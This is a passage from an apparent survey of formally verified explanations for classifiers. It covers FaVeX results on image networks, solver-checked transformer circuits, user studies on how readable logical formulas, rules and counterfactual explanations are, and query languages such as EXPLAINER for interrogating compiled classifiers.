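De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, had already explained a much larger network on the same photographs, though that network had no residual connections. Their program, FaVeX, tests pixels in batches and switches to single pixels when batches stop helping. It reuses work from earlier queries and starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers. Each query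 had a time limit, 60 seconds for the two larger networks.

| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | ε | Images tested | Time per image, standard | Time per image, undecided pixels left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 157,000 | 100 | 2/255 | 100 | 14 seconds | not reported |
| Three-layer convolutional | 218,000 | 24,600 | 8/255 | 10 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 17.2 million | 230,000 | 16/255 | 3 | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

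The first two networks have similar numbers of parameters, but the second has about 250 times as many ReLUs and took about 650 times as long. Some of the extra time may come from the larger ε.

The last two columns differ in how they treat queries that exceed the time limit. The standard method keeps the pixel in the explanation, since the verifier could not prove it irrelevant. On the two convolutional networks, every pixel in every explanation was there for this reason. The seven-layer network's explanations for handwritten digits contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, none of which the verifier had shown to be necessary.

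De Palma and her colleagues' alternative puts such pixels in a separate group of unknowns and lets them keep varying during later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same digits, the explanations grew slightly, to 457 pixels, but the program found counterexamples for 207 of them, and the time fell from 4 hours to 74 minutes. A user can look first at those 207 pixels, which are known to matter.

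The seven-layer network is the largest in any of these studies, with 17.2 million parameters, compared with 25 in the networks that Shi and colleagues compiled. The guarantees also differ. In Shi and colleagues' example, three white pixels guarantee a network's decision for all 2²⁵³ ways of filling in the rest of the image. The seven-layer network's explanation fixes more than half of the pixels in each digit image, and its guarantee holds only if the others change by at most a quarter of the brightness range. The network's designers had also trained it to resist small changes, which makes it easier to verify than an ordinary network of the same size. The results cover only three images, which is too few for a reliable average.

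Verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art models, according to both papers on neural additive models. FaVeX works only for feedforward ReLU networks.

### Transformers

Language models are built from transformers, which are harder for these methods for reasons besides size. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the network does not divide into linear pieces as a ReLU network does. Its inputs are words or parts of words, which have no direct equivalent of a small change in brightness. De Palma and her colleagues expect that verification would need substantial changes to handle language.

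*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers for a narrower purpose, to check circuits in the sense of small parts of a transformer that each carry out one task, rather than logical circuits. An SMT solver checks whether such a part makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a stated range. It can also check whether each connection is necessary and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave the decision unchanged. The paper reports that attempts to find verifiable parts in already trained models failed, so it instead builds models whose parts a solver can check. It does not aim to verify complete language models.

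## Whether people can read these explanations

A program can compute an explanation that is correct but too long or too unfamiliar for a person to use. After compilation, a reader can look at the circuit, a single sufficient reason, or the complete reason.

A circuit is hard to read because of its size. Darwiche and Marquis compare circuit languages without considering readability. Following one case through an OBDD is still easy, because a path tests each feature at most once, so a path through the 630-node diagram for votes in Congress has at most 16 tests. But the path includes tests that made no difference to the decision, and identifying them requires comparing the path with many others.

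A sufficient reason leaves out the facts that made no difference, but it can still be long. In the same study, the shortest reason for classifying one member as a Republican contains nine votes. Reasons for image classifications are also hard to read because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Someone who sees 452 highlighted pixels will probably look for a shape and check whether it resembles the digit, but the guarantee doesn't depend on resemblance.

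A complete reason can contain many sufficient reasons. The Republican's decision has 30, and decisions by the digit tree that Darwiche and Ji tested had 1,833 on average. A circuit can store them compactly by nesting its gates, but the reader then has to work through a deep formula instead of a long list.

None of the experiments below gave people explanations computed from a compiled classifier, and there may be no such experiment yet. The closest ones used logical formulas in compiled forms, if-then rules, and approximate versions of sufficient and contrastive explanations.

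### Formulas in compiled forms

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested whether the logical forms that help computers also help people. They simulated agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game called chopsticks. For each agent, they wrote a formula summarising when it takes a certain action, such as merging left, and rewrote that formula in several logical languages. Participants read the formulas in English as indented lists, with phrases such as "all of" and "one or both of", then decided whether the agent would take the action in a given situation. Some agents behaved absurdly, for example by merging into an occupied lane, so participants could not rely on common sense.

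The 25 participants, recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered 60 questions each. They answered 92.6 per cent correctly, took an average of 32.5 seconds per question, and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5. The table gives the p-value for the effect of each factor on each measure.

| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting (driving, triage, chopsticks) | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
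| Size of the formula | 0.946 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Negated "and" or "or" | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
| AND-decomposable | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.040 |
| Every or-gate branches on one variable | 0.884 | 0.025 | 0.404 |
| Deterministic | 0.502 | 0.698 | 0.513 |
| "Or" of "ands" | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| "And" of "ors" | 0.836 | 0.695 | 0.424 |

The setting and the size of the formula mattered far more than its logical form. Branching on one variable at a time, as OBDDs do, made people slower, and decomposability made them more confident. The evidence for these effects is weak, because the last six rows contain 18 tests, and about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. An "or" of "ands", which many researchers assume to be the most readable form, did no better than the others, though most participants picked a flat list as the easiest form when asked. One participant called a d-DNNF formula with four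 levels of nesting "tedious but easy to follow". With 25 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between forms.

The main experiment left out some compiled forms. In pilot studies, participants were unwilling to work through a list of every satisfying instance or a smooth d-DNNF circuit. Smoothing adds parts such as F ∨ ¬F, which are always true and so lengthen the text without adding information.

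Participants in the study judged only whether fairly small formulas were true in given situations. They did not have to identify which facts mattered or what would have changed the outcome.

### Length, new concepts and negation

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length and structure of if-then rules. The rules recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether it would still be right after one observation changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367, because nearly all the others failed the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time participants took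 to answer correctly.

| Change | Food rules | Medicine rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out inside the rules instead of defined separately | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| "What if" question instead of prediction (length experiment) | 13.7 | 21.0 |

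Repetition had no statistically significant effect. Length had a significant effect for only one kind of rule, which was medicine according to the paper's table and food according to its text.

A new concept added about six times as much time as a new rule. The earlier *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also found that people took 12 to 15 seconds longer when concepts were defined separately. Each shared part of a circuit is a separately defined concept for the reader, so in a small formula it may be better to repeat a condition than to name it. Repetition is impractical in a large formula. Reading the 1,048,576 sufficient reasons in the degree example would take 12 days at one second each.

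None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. They had also removed the people most likely to make mistakes. "What if" questions did lower accuracy. In the experiments on length, with the medicine rules, the odds of a correct answer to these questions were about a quarter of the odds for prediction questions. With the food rules, they were less than a fifth. People therefore seem to have most trouble working out for themselves the information that a necessary reason would provide.

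Negation also makes formulas harder to understand. In Booth and colleagues' study, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as a difficult phrase. Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, timed 205 professional software developers as they worked out what short programs would print. More negations generally took longer, and double negations were especially troublesome. A negated "or" took slightly longer than the equivalent "and" of two negations, but a negated "and" took as long as the equivalent "or" of two negations.

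NNF circuits negate only variables, so they use forms that the developers were no slower with in this test. The developers were also quicker with true literals than with false ones, and every literal in a sufficient reason is true of the applicant. Both comparisons tested people who use logic at work on expressions with a few variables, so the results may not carry over to applicants.

### Checking what a formula guarantees

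Deciding whether a formula is true in one situation is much easier than deciding what holds in every situation that satisfies it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the harder task with signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. The 62 participants saw a simulated game of capture the flag and a formula that constrained one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

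Participants were right 45 per cent of the time, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. Their accuracy did not depend significantly on whether they saw a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree, or on how long and deeply nested the formula was. Familiarity with formal logic helped a little. Participants tended to accept formulas as valid, so they were usually right when a formula guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it allowed a loss. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

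The indented text resembled the lists on which Booth and colleagues measured 92.6 per cent accuracy. Temporal logic, the game and the third possible answer may all explain part of the gap, but the need to consider every case probably explains much of it. Checking a sufficient reason also requires considering every case, since the reason must hold for every way of filling in the missing features. A program can do this reliably, but a reader who sees the reason and the classifier's formula probably cannot check the claim by inspection, and may accept a false one.

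Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None of the 25 relevant papers they found had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Tests of rules, sufficient conditions and counterfactuals

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) comes close to testing sufficient reasons. Participants saw a photograph, an image recogniser's prediction and an explanation based on concepts (meaningful parts of an image) instead of pixels. Some explanations scored how much each concept contributed, and others gave a set of concepts sufficient for the prediction. The study measured how often people were willing to predict what the recogniser would do with other images (coverage) and how often those predictions were right (precision). With sufficient conditions, coverage was 3.0 per cent higher and precision 8.1 per cent higher.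 In a similar task with counterfactual explanations, the gains were 6.8 and 14.2 per cent.

The sufficient conditions came from an adapted version of the Anchors tool, so the result supports this form of explanation but doesn't show that making it exact helps people. It also suggests that concepts could make image explanations readable, but a compiler would then need a classifier that takes concepts as inputs.

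Other experiments compared rules with scores or counterfactuals. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 24 participants recruited at a university thought aloud while they predicted a classifier's output. Those with rules followed them test by test from the root of a tree. A common strategy with weights was to use only their signs, which suggests that many readers may overlook small differences between importance scores.

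Results on counterfactuals are mixed:

- *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested a wide range of explanations on 286 people, including decision trees, feature importance and confidence scores, and highlights the benefits of counterfactuals.
- *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that counterfactuals improved performance on a forecasting task about business processes, but that people were less satisfied with them and found them less simple. Rules did better on both of those measures. Neither rules nor counterfactuals had a significant effect on people's confidence in their decisions.
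- In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactuals lowered people's overall understanding of the information on the screen. Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve said that they were hard to understand and lacked reasoning.
- *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict a system's decisions without reliably making them more confident.

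These studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. For example, a counterfactual can help someone answer questions correctly and still be unpleasant to read. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) also describe earlier findings on contrastive and selective explanations as inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found similar inconsistency in results on trust, usability, understanding and performance.

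These studies show that people can use short rules and "what if" statements, but not whether they can use several alternative reasons at once, or whether a guarantee that a reason is exact makes a difference. Testing the effect of the guarantee would require an experiment that compares an exact reason with an approximate one of the same length for the same decision.

### What exactness adds for a reader

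The main argument for exactness is that readers cannot detect errors in an explanation. Someone told that an anchor settled a decision can't tell whether half its facts are irrelevant, or whether the decision often changes even when all those facts stay the same. An explanation may seem clearer because it leaves out cases that don't fit. In a pilot study for *LIMEtree* (2020), all participants called LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use, but they did worse with them than with a more faithful tree. The paper concludes that they were overconfident about LIME.

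Completeness may matter as well. In a 2013 study of a recommendation system, cited by Lage and colleagues, Kulesza and others separated soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth") and found that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of the system. A sufficient reason is sound but may omit other reasons for the same decision, so a reader may wrongly conclude that losing any fact in it would reverse the decision. The complete reason prevents this mistake if the reader can follow it.

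The benefit of an exact explanation depends on how inaccurate the alternative is. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, people misjudged 7.4 per cent of simple formulas. Someone who applied a rule with a precision of 0.95 without mistakes would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time, so replacing it with a longer exact rule could increase errors. But Narodytska and colleagues found that anchors on income data had an average precision of only 0.67. At that precision, an exact rule could help even readers who sometimes misread it.

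One objection to exact explanations is that people want a few contrastive causes instead of a full account. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes sufficient reasons as answers to "why?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "why not?". In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne's argument that people affected by a decision often prefer to know how they could get a better outcome. This is a reason not to give them sufficient or complete reasons, but it isn't an objection to exactness, since necessary reasons are both exact and contrastive.

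When features have more than two possible values, however, changing the values in a necessary reason may not change the decision, as the rejection based on SAT scores showed. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method that names only the values to change, and not their replacements, has this problem for some decisions. In their example, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would still pick the cinema if the weather were mild, if the friend liked climbing instead, or if the weather were mild and the friend liked skiing.

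People may also want explanations that are not about the decision function. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 382 participants judged explanations of how self-driving cars behaved. They preferred explanations that referred to a purpose, which a class formula does not contain, over counterfactual ones.

These explanations also don't show why a rule makes sense. The applicant with F, E and G is admitted partly because they are a first-time applicant, and a reader will ask why that should count. Part of the answer is in the network's probabilities, which compilation discards, and the network never contained the history behind the data. The complaint in the loan study that rules lacked reasoning may come from the same need to know why a rule makes sense.

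Readers may fill this gap with guesses. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which trained computer scientists fell back on informal reasoning when a formal specification referred to real things. Someone who reads "good grade average" may assume a passed exam, although the classifier doesn't require one. Several of the experiments above prevented such guesses by using aliens, absurd drivers or meaningless shapes, so their results may not apply to people reading about their own loans or exams.

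*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) acknowledges that the features sufficient or necessary for a model may not be the ones people consider important, and calls for user studies and work with experts in each field. This mismatch can be informative. For example, an exact explanation would show that a medical classifier relies on a feature doctors consider irrelevant, which an explanation designed to sound plausible might hide.

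### Shorter, factored and summarised reasons

One way to help readers is to show only a shortest sufficient reason. If every combination of features counts equally, a shortest reason also covers the most cases. For the applicant who is positive on everything, W ∧ G applies to four instances and each of the longer reasons to two. But the shortest reason may still be long, as in the nine-vote example, although constraints or a small allowance for error can shorten it. People also do not always prefer less detail. *Explainable agency* (2024) compared logical explanations at several levels of abstraction. On average, people rated the full version 5.89 for sufficient detail and a shortened version 5.51, but their ratings of how well they understood the two did not differ significantly.

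Selecting which reason to give also gives the selector power. In the example of Scott, Robin and April, the university could tell Robin that she got in because she passed the exam, was a first-time applicant and had good grades. This is a true sufficient reason, but it hides the classifier's bias towards rich hometowns. A rule such as "always give a shortest reason" limits this freedom, but still leaves a choice when several reasons tie for shortest.

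Another approach is to keep all the reasons but write them compactly. The complete reason for the applicant who is positive on everything has three alternatives, with eight literals in total. We can factor it into

(W ∧ G) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ (W ∨ G)),

which has six. In English, an even shorter version is possible: the applicant met at least two of three conditions, namely work experience, good grades, and being a first-time applicant who passed the exam. A circuit of and-gates and or-gates has no gate for "at least two of", so a program that writes explanations for people would have to look for such patterns.

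Factoring replaces the degree rule's million reasons with 20 short requirements. This works because the rule itself consists of separate requirements. A classifier learned from data may have no such structure, and then its reason circuit may be no easier to read than the original circuit. Lage and colleagues' results also suggest that each named part, such as "first-time applicant who passed the exam", adds to reading time.

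A third option is to replace the reasons with a score for each feature. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies the two simplest summaries. A feature is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason and relevant if it appears in at least one. For the applicant with only W and G, both are necessary and the other features are irrelevant. For the applicant who is positive on all four features, every feature is relevant and none is necessary, so the summary does not distinguish between them.

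Finer scores require a choice of formula, and the table compares four for the applicant who is positive on everything. The last row shows the Shapley value, which the SHAP tool estimates. It takes the difference between this applicant's decision and the average decision, and divides it among the features. Each feature gets its average effect over all orders in which one could fix the features. Here every instance has equal weight, and admission counts as 1 and rejection as 0.

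| Score | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sufficient reasons that include the feature | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same, with each reason's weight divided among its features | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Share of necessary reasons that include the feature | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The first row treats all features alike, although W and G together guarantee admission and F and E together do not. The other rows rank W and G higher, but no row shows which combinations guarantee admission. The scores in the first three rows also require counting the reasons, which can be computationally hard.

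*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with sets of sufficient reasons and argues that the values can mislead people about which features matter. The admissions classifier is a mild example. For the applicant with only W and G, the Shapley values are 0.36 each for W and G and −0.05 each for F and E, although F and E appear in no sufficient reason. The negative values are not errors, because failing the exam lowers an applicant's chances when the other features are unknown. But a reader could wrongly conclude from them that F and E affected this decision, when W and G alone were enough to determine it.

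### Asking instead of reading

A person with a particular question may not need to read the complete reason. With a query language, the user states the question and a program searches for the answer. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents such a language for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes.

Its formulas are about partial instances, which give values to some features and leave the others blank. The language has four basic relations. The first, y ⊆ x, holds when x agrees with y on every feature that has a value in y. Another compares how many features have values in two partial instances. AllPos(y) holds if every completion of y gets a positive decision, and AllNeg(y) holds if every completion gets a negative one. For the admissions classifier, AllPos holds when W and G are positive and the rest is blank.

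Users can build explanations from these parts. For example, a sufficient reason for admitting x is a y ⊆ x that satisfies AllPos but stops satisfying it if any of y's values is left blank.

A slightly different query tests whether an admission was biased with respect to first-time status. It looks for a y ⊆ x that leaves F blank and satisfies AllPos, and if there is none, the decision is biased. Other queries in the language find necessary and relevant features, the nearest instance with a different decision, and the most distant instance with the same decision. For the applicant with only W and G, losing one feature can lead to rejection, but someone who differs on three features, with F and E instead of G, is still admitted.

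Arenas and colleagues developed EXPLAINER because an earlier language, FOIL, could not express some important explanations and had queries that were too hard to evaluate. FOIL can define minimal sufficient reasons but not shortest ones. The proof uses a classifier that accepts an instance if its first n features are all positive or its last p features are. An all-positive instance has two minimal sufficient reasons, one with n values and one with p values. Once n is large enough, any fixed FOIL formula fails to distinguish p = n from p = n + 1, so it cannot determine whether the second reason is a shortest one. EXPLAINER avoids this by comparing the number of filled-in features directly. FOIL also has queries that are hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, even on decision trees.

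Compiling a classifier into a circuit is useful even if nobody looks at the circuit, because a program can query it. If the program can check AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time, as it can on decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, it can answer any fixed EXPLAINER query with a fixed number of calls to a satisfiability solver. A related language, OPT-FOIL, returns an actual explanation that is minimal under an order the user chooses, such as the number of features, using a polynomial number of solver calls.

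The answer to a query can be as short as yes or no, however large the circuit, but writing the query takes skill. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Greenman and others on linear temporal logic, in which students and researchers tended to do well at translating formulas into English but showed many misconceptions when translating English into formulas. A system for applicants would probably have to offer ready-made questions or translate questions from ordinary language, and if it mistranslated one, it would correctly answer a question the applicant hadn't asked. Arenas and colleagues claim only theorems as contributions, so whether people without training in logic could use the query language is an open question.

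Users also have to know what to ask. For example, a biased classifier admitted Bob because he was male or from a rich hometown. He would miss the bias if he asked about the two features separately.
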